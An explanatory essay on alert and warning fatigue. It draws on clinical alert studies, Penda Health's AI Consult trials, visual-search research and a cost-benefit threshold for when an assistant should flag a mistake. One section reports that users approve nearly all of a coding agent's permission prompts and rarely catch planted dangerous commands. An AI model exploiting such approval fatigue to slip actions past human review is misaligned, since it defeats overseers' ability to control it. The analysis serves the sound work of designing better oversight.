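The controllers also had two advantages that a designer might be able to give other people. The evidence was already in front of them, so they could check an alert almost instantly, and they were already looking for the same danger. A bookkeeper can quickly check an alert about a $48,000 payment if the alert shows the $4,800 invoice beside the payment. If the alert contains only a note that the amount looks unusual, she has to find the invoice herself or rely on her general opinion of the assistant.

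### Is ignoring warnings sometimes the right decision?

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that rejecting security advice is often rational. Security experts tend not to count the time people spend following their advice. Herley estimated that if internet users spent one minute a day reading web addresses to avoid phishing, that time would be worth about a hundred times all the money lost to phishing. He also wrote that, as far as anyone could tell, all certificate warnings were false alarms.

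Under this argument, the question is whether obeying a warning is worth the effort, rather than whether people obey it. By that standard, doctors whose allergy alerts are nearly always wrong may be right to ignore most of them.

An alert that is usually wrong can still be worth checking. If the bookkeeper checks all 80 of her alerts at half a minute each, she spends 40 minutes and finds 8 real mistakes, or one every five minutes. That time is well spent if the mistakes are worth thousands of dollars, even though nine alerts in ten are needless. Herley reached the opposite conclusion because he was considering advice that requires daily effort from everyone to prevent a fairly rare loss. His argument applies much less to a browser's malware warning, which appears seldom and is usually correct.

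Herley's estimate is an average across users, so it doesn't show whether a particular person should heed a particular warning. Most people lose nothing to phishing and a few lose a great deal, and an employee who ignores a warning may expose the whole company's network while bearing little of the loss.

Rational choice doesn't explain all the neglect either. In the app store experiment, both groups of students faced the same risks, rules and rewards. If they had only been weighing the risks against the rewards, the appearance of the screen should have made no difference, but it accounted for a 21-point gap.

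### Overload and repetition

Ancker and colleagues tried to separate overload from desensitization caused by repetition. They analysed the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013. Besides drug alerts, the clinicians received reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, usually when they opened a patient's record. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year.

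Clinicians who saw more patients, or had more appointments in a year, accepted about the same share of alerts as their colleagues. But for each additional reminder a clinician received per appointment, the likelihood of accepting a reminder dropped by 30 percent. About a quarter of the reminders had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient that year, and the likelihood of acceptance fell by 10 percent for every five-percentage-point increase in that share.

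Ancker and colleagues conclude that clinicians struggle to pick out the useful alerts among many useless ones, especially when the patient has several illnesses. The evidence about overload comes mostly from the reminders, because clinicians accepted less than 1 percent of the drug alerts, so few that the team could learn little from them.

A simpler explanation for the effect of repetition may be that the records count one decision several times. If a patient refuses a flu vaccine in October, the doctor will dismiss the reminder then and probably again in November and December, which adds three overrides to the records. Chrome's repeated certificate warnings inflated its clickthrough rate in much the same way. Consistent with this explanation, clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode later repeats for the same patient 87.9 percent of the time, compared with 51.9 percent if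 they had accepted it the first time. Clinicians who received more repeats would have lower acceptance rates even if they read every reminder attentively. Removing the repeats would still save them time, but a later fall in the override rate wouldn't prove that they had become more attentive.

The researchers looked for desensitization by tracking six new reminders for at least six months. If clinicians were getting used to a reminder, its acceptance rate should have started high and then dropped. This happened with only one, a flu vaccine reminder, and the researchers suspect its rate dropped because many patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance rates for two others rose slowly and then fell, and the other three showed no clear pattern.

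The study is weak evidence against habituation, even though its result seems to contradict the experiments. The clinicians had used the same records system for years, and a new reminder presumably looked like the thousands they had already dismissed. If habituation carries over between messages that look alike, clinicians would have been used to the new reminders from the first day, and their response rate would not have started high and then fallen. Ancker and colleagues also note that their clinicians received so many alerts that any further desensitization might have been hard to see. Six reminders is also a very small sample. The study does suggest, though, that replacing old alerts with new ones in the same format won't achieve much.

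In *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, Embi and Leonard (2012) did find a decline in responses to alerts that asked doctors to consider patients for a clinical trial. Doctors responded to about 50 percent of these alerts at the beginning and about 35 percent after 36 weeks, according to Ancker and colleagues. That is a much slower fall than the students' in the app store. It isn't clear that habituation caused it. The doctors may have learned that few of their patients were suitable, or lost interest in the trial. Even after 36 weeks, the response rate was higher than for most drug alerts.

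Research on overload from other settings is mixed. In an earlier study of interaction alerts for the blood thinner warfarin, expert reviewers identified inappropriate overrides, and the only factor associated with them was the number of less important alerts that appeared at the same time. This finding is more informative than an overall override rate because it concerns overrides that were mistakes. In a trial of public health messages, the odds that people remembered what a message said dropped by 41 percent for each additional message per week. But an influential review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts a system produced and the share that users overrode, and a later hospital study found none either. Ancker and colleagues cite all of these studies. Comparisons between hospitals may hide an effect that exists within each one, because a hospital with more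 alerts may also have more useful ones.

The finding that workload doesn't matter also needs some caution, because the number of appointments in a year is a poor measure of how rushed a doctor is. A doctor who works two days a week may have few appointments and still run late all day. The researchers had no data on interruptions or time pressure, which doctors say matter. *Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care* (Litchfield, 2025) reviewed nine studies of family doctors' opinions and reports that short consultations kept them from dealing with many alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one hospital doctor described opening a patient's chart "with a very specific goal" and meeting an alert about something else. A doctor may close an alert like this even if it is correct, new and the only one that day.

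### Why rare problems are easy to miss

Habituation and overload are both reasons to show people fewer warnings, but research on visual search suggests that this may not be enough. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop looking sooner and become more willing to decide that nothing is there.

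The result of this experiment depends on the share of pictures that contain a target, and a hospital can cut its alerts without changing the share that are correct. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant drops nine in ten of its alerts at random. She now sees 8 instead of 80, and will probably be less overloaded and less habituated. But still only about one in eight is right, so she has good reason to expect no real error when she opens one. To change that expectation, the assistant has to drop the false alarms and keep the true ones.

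Rarity also makes it hard for people to catch the mistakes a system misses. The assistant in the example flags 8 of the 10 mistakes, which leaves 2 among the 920 payments it doesn't flag. A bookkeeper who carefully reads all 920 is looking for a mistake that occurs about once in 460 payments, which is rarer than any target in Wolfe's experiment. She may well miss it even if the lack of a flag doesn't make her less careful.

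The comparison with luggage isn't exact, because an alert usually points to a particular problem, while Wolfe's participants had to search a whole picture without help. Some of their misses may also have been mistaken keypresses. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, most of the extra misses disappeared. People had apparently got into a rhythm of answering "no" and noticed the tool just after pressing the key. Letting people undo a dismissal might likewise recover some wrongly dismissed alerts.

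In later experiments with a more realistic baggage search, Wolfe's group found that the effect was hard to remove. Short sessions with many targets and feedback did help people stay alert to rare targets afterwards. Airports do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into real scans. A hospital or an accounts department could plant test errors too, but each one would take time and add to the alerts people have to handle.

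## How do people respond when an AI model raises the alarm?

Most drug alerts and browser warnings follow fixed rules, which can't account for exceptions that nobody wrote into them. A language model can read the whole record, so in principle it could catch more kinds of mistake with fewer false alarms. Some of the fullest evidence on whether people act on such alerts comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship. AI Consult, a tool based on a language model, checks the officers' notes during the visit.

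Penda first tried simpler tools, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). In 2019 and 2020 it added rule-based reminders for some common conditions to its records system. Within a year, and with help from other quality programmes, clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40 percent to over 90 percent. But the rules covered only a small part of what Penda's clinicians see in a day.

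The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, could comment on any visit, but only if the clinician pressed a button. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians used it in 46.8 percent of 78,366 consultations between July and September of that year. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 of its early responses and gave 85 one of the top two scores on a five-point scale. The team also found many cases where clinicians had ignored correct and useful advice. Because clinicians had to request the advice, the tool could also do little for those who didn't suspect a mistake.

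### How AI Consult works

The version Penda introduced in January 2025 runs automatically. When a clinician fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The model's instructions include a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of good and bad notes. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

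Green means the model detected no problem, and the clinician sees a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a problem that could endanger the patient, and it opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. She can then continue without changing her decision.

Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. An early version showed nothing when the notes were fine, and clinicians waited in case a warning was coming, so Penda added the green tick. It had also tried checking the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. Facebook's programmers similarly complained about bug reports that arrived after they had moved on to other work.

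### Setting the thresholds

Penda's team set the threshold for a red alert in the model's instructions, which described what should count as red, yellow or green and gave examples of each. The team rewrote this guidance when clinicians complained. Korom and colleagues report that when the threshold was too low, the excess of alerts was immediately obvious, and they warn that clinicians may start to ignore alerts when there are too many.

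In early tests, the model often raised red alerts because the clinician had left something out of the patient's history. These alerts were "not unreasonable", but clinicians would have had to change their note-taking drastically to satisfy them, so Penda made the standard more lenient. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, because the choice of tests and the diagnosis depend on them. Google would have counted the alerts about history as effective false positives, meaning alerts that are correct but not worth the user's trouble.

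Other needless alerts occurred because the model lacked information about how the clinics worked. Some called for tests that Penda couldn't perform. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) mentions others about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. A programming fault could also produce repeated alerts. If a red alert about one field appeared while the clinician was typing in the next, acknowledging it triggered a check of the half-written field, which could produce another red alert. Engineers found the loop in testing and removed it.

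Red alerts were still common. When the 2025 study began, the model's first check of at least one part of the notes came back red in about 45 percent of visits. The typical clinician with access to the tool contributed 395 visits over eleven weeks and would have seen red alerts in roughly 160 of them. It is hard to keep treating an alert as an emergency when it appears that often.

### Shadow mode

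Penda gave the tool to half of its clinicians and ran it in "shadow mode" for the others. The software made the same checks and recorded the same colours for this second group, but did not show them to the clinicians. Penda therefore knew which alerts the comparison group would have received and what those clinicians did without them.

Most studies of overrides lack this comparison. In the shadow group, the model's first check was red in 45 to 50 percent of visits, but only about 40 percent of visits ended with an unresolved red. Some problems disappeared because the clinician finished the notes or thought of the missing test herself. Someone who looked only at the clinicians with the tool would credit the alerts with corrections like these, which clinicians would have made anyway.

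### The 2025 study

The study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025 and covered nearly 40,000 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. Penda decided at random which clinicians in each clinic got the tool. Afterwards, 108 physicians read the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits and recorded any clinically meaningful errors, without knowing the study was about an AI tool. The table shows how much less often they found errors in the notes of clinicians who had the tool. "First month" is an introductory period when clinicians had been trained but Penda was not yet actively encouraging them to use the tool.

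| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from March, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

These are relative reductions. The figures that Korom and colleagues report imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 percent of visits and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 percent. The improvement is useful, but the physicians still found a treatment error in nearly half of the visits where the clinician had the tool.

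In the first month, clinicians mostly ignored the red alerts. Between 35 and 40 percent of their visits ended with an unresolved red alert, a share barely lower than the shadow group's. OpenAI attributes this to clinicians not knowing how important the red alerts were. Poor advice was not the main explanation, since Penda's team reviewed the alerts and found them generally good.

Penda then began promoting the tool. Managers and respected colleagues explained it, discussed real cases where someone had acted on a red alert, and coached individuals every week. Penda also told clinicians how often their visits ended in red and how they ranked among their peers, which surprised many of them. The share of visits ending in red fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool but stayed at 40 percent in the shadow group.

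Not everyone responded, and an average of 20 percent can include a group that still ignores almost everything. The clinician at the tenth percentile, among the best at resolving alerts, went from leaving 20 percent of visits in red to none. At the ninetieth percentile, the rate got worse again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had lost all interest in the tool.

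### Was it the coaching?

Coaching is a plausible cause of the improvement, but Penda made several other changes at about the same time. During the first month, its staff watched clinicians at work and found that the software was slow, so advice often arrived too late to be useful. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, and the team revised the thresholds to remove needless alerts. Part of the coaching also had little to do with attention to alerts. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the visit, when the patient might already have collected the medicine, and Penda persuaded them to write during the visit instead. Alerts are easier to follow when they arrive in time, so these changes could have improved the response even if clinicians' opinions of the alerts stayed the same.

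The study didn't assign coaching at random, so it can't separate these causes. The difference between the two periods is also less certain than the table suggests. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the reduction in treatment errors overlap, running from −3.0 to 11.1 percent in the first month and from 6.8 to 18.3 percent afterwards. The drop in unresolved reds is much clearer, because Penda had that data for every visit.

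But unresolved reds are an imperfect measure of better care. After a clinician edits her notes, the model checks them again, and the alert counts as resolved if the new colour is yellow or green. She might have examined the patient more thoroughly, or she might just have added a sentence to clear the alert. Once Penda began ranking clinicians by this number, they had a reason to add such sentences. The physicians who rated the visits also saw only the notes. Errors in taking the history fell the most, and these are probably the easiest to repair with extra writing.

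The patients' own reports are inconclusive. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8 percent of those in the AI group and 4.3 percent of those in the other group said they weren't feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60 percent of patients had no follow-up data.

Clinicians with the tool began making fewer of the mistakes it checks for. The share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45 to 35 percent, while the shadow group's rate hardly changed. Hospitals usually reduce alerts by switching some of them off, but these clinicians seem to have triggered fewer because they learned from them. They may partly have learned to write notes in a way the model is less likely to flag.

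OpenAI had an interest in a good result. It paid for the study, advised on the tool's development, selected the physicians who rated the visits, took part in the analysis, and employs several of the paper's authors. The physicians did not know the study's purpose, which protects against the most obvious bias, but they agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa scores between 0.22 and 0.29).

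### The randomised trial

A second team then tested nearly the same tool in a trial designed around patients' health (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). The team randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without AI Consult from April to July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

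The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a missed diagnosis. This happened to 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 percent). After the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were lower in the AI group (odds ratio 0.77), but the interval of 0.55 to 1.08 is also consistent with no effect.

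The adjusted result favours the tool, although the raw percentages don't. The two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, this imbalance makes the raw comparison misleading.

The trial is better at ruling out a large benefit than a small one. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2 percent to 1 percent. Their estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Treatment failure is also an indirect measure of whether clinicians listened to alerts, because most primary care patients recover even after a mediocre consultation.

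The control group may also have benefited from the tool. The trial began only four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network and with about the same number of clinicians, so many of them presumably took part in both. If some clinicians in the control group had learned from AI Consult in the previous weeks, the difference between the groups would shrink. Agweyu and colleagues also mention that clinicians who share a building can pass on what they have learned.

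### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, a total of 91.8 percent. They rated it somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42 cases and were neutral about 40. In the Seoul emergency department, by contrast, reviewers found about 7 percent of alerts appropriate.

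The panel then judged whether each clinician's response was clinically justified.

| What the clinician did | Alerts | Response justified | Response not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it in part | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |

Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5 percent of cases. They rejected it in 23.2 percent (232 cases), and the panel thought only 18 of those rejections were justified. Overall, the panel found 71.6 percent of the responses unjustified. These clinicians look much like the doctors in Hospital A, who had good alerts and mostly failed to act on them.

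However, the large middle group makes them different from Hospital A. A clinician who orders the test the model suggested but keeps her original prescription has probably read the alert and chosen from it rather than dismissing it outright. She may have chosen sensibly, had a patient who couldn't pay for everything, or done the quickest item because her waiting room was full. The trial doesn't show which. It also didn't compare these responses with those of a shadow group, so some of the partly followed advice may be what the clinician would have done anyway.

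The panel's verdicts may be too harsh, because its members judged each response after reading the model's advice, and a reader who agrees with a recommendation is likely to think poorly of someone who ignored it. The physicians in the 2025 study hadn't seen the advice, and they seem to have been more forgiving. They found a meaningful treatment error in 68.1 percent of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert about treatment, and a meaningful diagnostic error in 46.2 percent of visits that ended with one about diagnosis. The comparison is loose because these figures include visits from the shadow group, whose clinicians never saw the alerts.

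These results are compatible because advice can be safe and appropriate without being necessary. Suppose the model recommends ruling out anaemia in a tired patient whom the clinician has correctly diagnosed with an infection. A panel might well endorse the blood test, while another physician who read only the notes would find no mistake. "Appropriate" is a lower standard than the one used for positive predictive value, where an alert counts as a true positive only if there was a real mistake.

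### Does accuracy solve the problem?

Penda's experience suggests that making alerts more accurate is not enough by itself to overcome learned distrust. The quality team judged the advice to be good from the beginning of the 2025 study, but clinicians ignored most of it until the software became faster and Penda began coaching them. In the trial, where nobody offered additional incentives to use the tool, clinicians fully followed about one in five good alerts.

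Accuracy may still matter. Neither study gave some clinicians less accurate alerts for comparison, so neither can show how much lower the response would have been with worse alerts. Clinicians in the trial acted at least partly on 76.8 percent of the red alerts, while the Seoul physicians responded properly to 13 of the 28 correct alerts they received. The two settings differ too much for a firm comparison, but the gap is consistent with clinicians responding more often when alerts are more accurate.

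People also need time to learn that a new source is accurate, and until they do, its accuracy won't make them more likely to heed it. Clinicians who met AI Consult in January had presumably spent years clicking through other pop-ups, and habituation can carry over to a new message that looks like an old one. Penda's discussions of real cases may have worked because clinicians could learn from their colleagues' experience with the alerts as well as their own.

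### Approving a coding agent's actions

Unlike AI Consult, which checks a person's work, many AI assistants ask a person to check theirs. Coding agents, which write and run code on a programmer's computer, often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Such a request isn't quite an alert, because it appears whether or not there is reason for concern. If the bookkeeper's assistant asked her to approve all 1,000 payments instead of flagging 80, one request in a hundred would concern a real mistake, compared with one in ten of the flags.

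Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly all of its permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, reports that users accepted 93 percent of them, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 percent. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, so the increase is weak evidence that people are becoming less careful.

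A 97 percent approval rate also doesn't prove that people aren't reading the prompts, just as Hospital B's override rate didn't prove that people weren't reading its alerts. Anthropic concedes that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work, a much higher rate than for permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine some kinds of request more closely. It may be right, since plans come up less often than permission prompts and a programmer can judge a plan against what she wanted. But she may also reject a plan because she prefers another approach or has just thought of something to add. Such preferences don't arise when the agent asks to list the files in a folder, so the difference between the two rates is weaker evidence about attention than it seems.

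An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work with the agent on a coding task. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that appeared after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

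That looks like habituation within a single sitting, and it fits the quick decline that Vance and his colleagues saw when they showed people the same warnings repeatedly. Two other explanations could account for part of it. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so the people who reached the fiftieth may have been less careful from the start. Someone who has seen 50 harmless commands in a row also has reason to expect another one, so part of this could be the same effect that makes people miss rare targets in luggage scans.

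The setting was also artificial. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and people in laboratory studies of browser warnings took more risks for similar reasons. A programmer whose own database is at stake might do better than 13.6 percent. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people are bad at spotting dangerous commands. Still, the rate was only 17 percent even early in a session, before testers had time to tire of the prompts, so fatigue can't explain much of the failure.

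Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on AI safety research and the management of AI agents, note that Perplexity and Anthropic have both identified "approval fatigue" as a central weakness of asking people to confirm each action. They also cite Anthropic research suggesting that experienced users both approve actions automatically and interrupt the agent more often. If so, a user who has stopped reading prompts may still be watching the work, and her approval rate would make her look careless even if she stepped in whenever the agent went wrong.

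### Caveats and questions in chat

Chatbots raise doubts less formally. Many display a standing notice that the answer may be wrong, and some hedge an individual answer or ask a question before giving one. Like a permission prompt, a standing notice appears every time, so it carries no information about the answer beside it.

There is little evidence that such notices change anything. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short paragraphs of advice on finance, medicine and AI. Some had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.40 when it was bold and 3.26 in a banner. The differences between placements were not statistically significant.

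Survey respondents who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.12, almost as high as everyone else did, so self-ratings of this kind probably measure very little. In written comments, some respondents took the AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said that it increased their confidence in the information. That is a reason to test whether caveats can backfire, though a few comments can't establish that they do.

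Expressing doubt about a particular answer seems to have more effect. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from a simulated AI search engine. When the system hedged in the first person, with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its usual explanations. They judged accuracy better when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence.

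A hedge takes almost no effort to read, but a clarifying question calls for a response. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) studied people using a search system that asked what they meant. Good questions improved both their results and their satisfaction, but people were better off with no question than with a poor or middling one. The study concerned ambiguous searches rather than mistaken instructions, but it suggests that when an assistant notices a possible mistake, a vague "Are you sure?" could be worse than silence. "The invoice says $4,800. Should I still pay $48,000?" gives a bookkeeper something she can answer at once.

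These chat studies show how people react to a caveat or a question in a short session, when it is still fairly new. None followed the same people through weeks of ordinary use, so they can't show whether a hedge still works after a user has read several hundred of them. The three-week decline among students in the app store experiment is a reason to doubt it, but those students saw a fixed screen, and a chatbot can word each objection differently. To find out, a company would have to record how often users changed course after its assistant flagged a mistake, and compare their first week with their tenth.

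### What people infer when there is no warning

A warning on one item can also change how people see the items without one. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) called this *The Implied Truth Effect*. They showed news headlines to 5,271 people online, with warnings on some of the false headlines for one group and no warnings for another. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them. But people who had seen warnings also rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate than the comparison group did. They seem to have assumed that someone had checked those headlines and found nothing wrong.

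In a second experiment, with 1,568 people, the researchers found the same pattern in people's willingness to share headlines. When they also marked some of the true headlines as verified, which made it clear that an unmarked headline hadn't been checked, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly.

Error-flagging can lead to the same inference. The bookkeeper may assume that her assistant has approved every payment it didn't flag. This is partly justified, because an unflagged payment is less likely to be wrong, but she may go too far and treat it as checked and correct. The size of the effect in news headlines is a poor guide to how much a missing flag would sway her, because she can check the invoices herself.

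Marking verified items, which worked for headlines, is riskier if the checker makes mistakes. AI Consult's green tick is such a mark, and it was not very reliable. The physicians in the 2025 study found a diagnostic error in 20.5 percent of visits where the model's last check of the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6 percent of visits where its last check of the treatment was green. Clinicians with the tool made fewer errors overall, so any false reassurance did not outweigh the benefit of the alerts. But clinicians who have learned to trust the red alerts may also trust the ticks, and coaching staff to heed the alerts could unintentionally increase that trust.

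## When is a possible mistake likely enough to flag?

Penda found its threshold for red alerts by trial and error, rewriting the model's instructions when clinicians complained. A designer can do some of this work in advance by calculating what share of an assistant's flags will be right and how likely a mistake must be to justify an interruption.

### Why most flags about rare mistakes are false

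Let b be the base rate of mistakes, s the assistant's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate, measured against the instructions with nothing wrong. Correct flags then make up s·b of all instructions and false flags f·(1 − b), which gives:

positive predictive value = s·b ÷ (s·b + f·(1 − b))

The table applies the formula to 1,000 instructions, with invented rates.

| Base rate (b) | Sensitivity (s) | False-alarm rate (f) | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
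|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.5% | 9 | about 5 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.5% | about 1 | about 5 | 15% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth raises the positive predictive value from 15 to 65 percent. If the assistant then moves to a team that makes a tenth as many mistakes, the value drops back to 15 percent, although the assistant hasn't changed. Catching every mistake (100 percent sensitivity) would raise the figure in the first row only to 17 percent.

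*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applied this reasoning to devices that warn drivers of a crash. Engineers had built alarms with high detection rates and low false-alarm rates, but collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of the warnings would be real.

The same arithmetic applies to language models, and their false-alarm rates are often worse than the invented ones above. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models that check citations. If 2 percent of citations are faulty, which is only an estimate, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags will be sound. This implies it was only about twice as likely to flag a faulty citation as a sound one. Even the best tool would raise four or five false alarms for each real catch when 1 to 2 percent of citations are faulty. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for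 Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) tested how often models called correct database queries defective. One version of DeepSeek-R1 did so 47 percent of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 33 percent, o1-preview 7 percent and o3-mini never. None of the differences between models was statistically significant, so the ranking may not be reliable, and newer models have replaced all of these.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of mistake. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), a model that checked engineering requirements raised no false alarms about whether a requirement was correct or appropriate, but many about whether it was ambiguous or followed the required form. An assistant's average rate can therefore hide a high rate for one or two types of flag, which users will learn to ignore, so a designer needs to do the calculation separately for each type.

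### When is one flag worth the interruption?

A flag with a 15 percent chance of being right may still be worth sending, depending on what the mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a particular instruction contains a mistake, B the loss that a heeded flag prevents, C the cost of a needless flag, and h the chance that the user heeds it. The expected benefit of speaking is p·h·B, because the flag helps only if there is a mistake and the user acts on it. The expected cost is (1 − p)·C. The assistant should speak when the benefit is greater, which rearranges to:

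p > C ÷ (hB + C)

Suppose a mistake does 100 times as much harm as a needless flag, so B = 100 and C = 1. If the user heeds every flag, the assistant should flag a possible mistake when its probability is above about 1 percent. If she heeds one in ten, the threshold rises to about 9 percent, because most flags then take up her time without preventing anything.

Meteorologists have an older version of this rule, which is to warn when p is greater than C ÷ L, where C is the cost of taking precautions and L is the loss they would prevent. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, the boy should cry wolf at a 10 percent chance, and up to nine in ten of his cries could be false. In this version, villagers who ignore the cry lose no work,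 so a lower response rate doesn't by itself change the threshold. But a bookkeeper spends a moment on a flag even if she dismisses it, so the assistant's rule includes h.

The loss B also depends on when the assistant speaks. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) model an agent that carries out a task in many steps, where one early error can spread. Asking the user to check every step is tedious, but asking only at the end risks having to restart the whole task. Their model times the checks by comparing how much of the user's time each option is expected to take.

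For large sums, the rule sets an extremely low threshold for asking. The bookkeeper's extra $43,200 might be gone for good, and half a minute of her time is worth perhaps 50 cents. Under the rule, the assistant should ask her whenever the chance of a mistake is at least 1 in 86,000, which in practice means asking about nearly every large payment.

### The credibility cost

The rule goes wrong because it treats h as fixed, but people respond less to a source that is often wrong. Flags that each pass the test can together make the user stop listening.

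Suppose 10 of the bookkeeper's 1,000 payments look suspicious, and each has a 50 percent chance of containing a mistake. Another 100 look slightly odd, and each has a 3 percent chance. B is still 100 and C is 1. If the assistant flags only the suspicious payments, she heeds 90 percent of the flags. If it flags the odd ones too, most flags are wrong and she heeds only 40 percent. These numbers are invented, including the size of the fall in h.

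| Payments flagged | Real mistakes | False flags | Chance she heeds a flag | Loss prevented minus cost of false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 suspicious | 5 | 5 | 90% | 450 − 5 = 445 |
| 10 suspicious and 100 odd | 8 | 102 | 40% | 320 − 102 = 218 |

The larger set of flags covers three more mistakes but does half as much good as the smaller set. Each extra flag still passes the test, because the odd payments have a 3 percent chance of a mistake and the threshold is 1.1 percent when she heeds 90 percent of flags and 2.4 percent when she heeds 40 percent. An assistant that tests each flag separately would therefore keep sending all 110 after she had started ignoring most of them.

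To correct this, the designer can add a credibility cost, K, to each false flag. In the example, the fall in h from 90 to 40 percent loses half of the 800 that the eight flags could have prevented. Spread over the 97 extra false flags, that is about 4 each. The rule becomes:

p > (C + K) ÷ (hB + C + K)

With K = 4, the bar is 5.3 percent for a user who heeds 90 percent of flags, so the assistant keeps flagging the suspicious payments and stops flagging the odd ones. In the earlier example, the bar rises from 1 to 4.8 percent for a user who heeds every flag, and from 9 to 33 percent for one who heeds 10 percent of them.

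The same quantities also determine how many false alarms a whole system can raise before it does more harm than good. *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates alarms about robots that may be failing, calculates a break-even false-alarm rate, above which stopping the robot at every alarm is worse than never stopping it. For the assistant, the equivalent is s·b·h·B ÷ ((1 − b)·(C + K)). With a 1 percent base rate and 90 percent sensitivity, the limit is 91 percent for a user who heeds every flag and never loses trust. If she heeds one flag in ten and K is 4, the limit is 1.8 percent. The first assistant in the table of 1,000 instructions, with a rate of 5 percent, would then be worse than one that never flags anything, while the one with a rate of 0.5 percent would still be useful.

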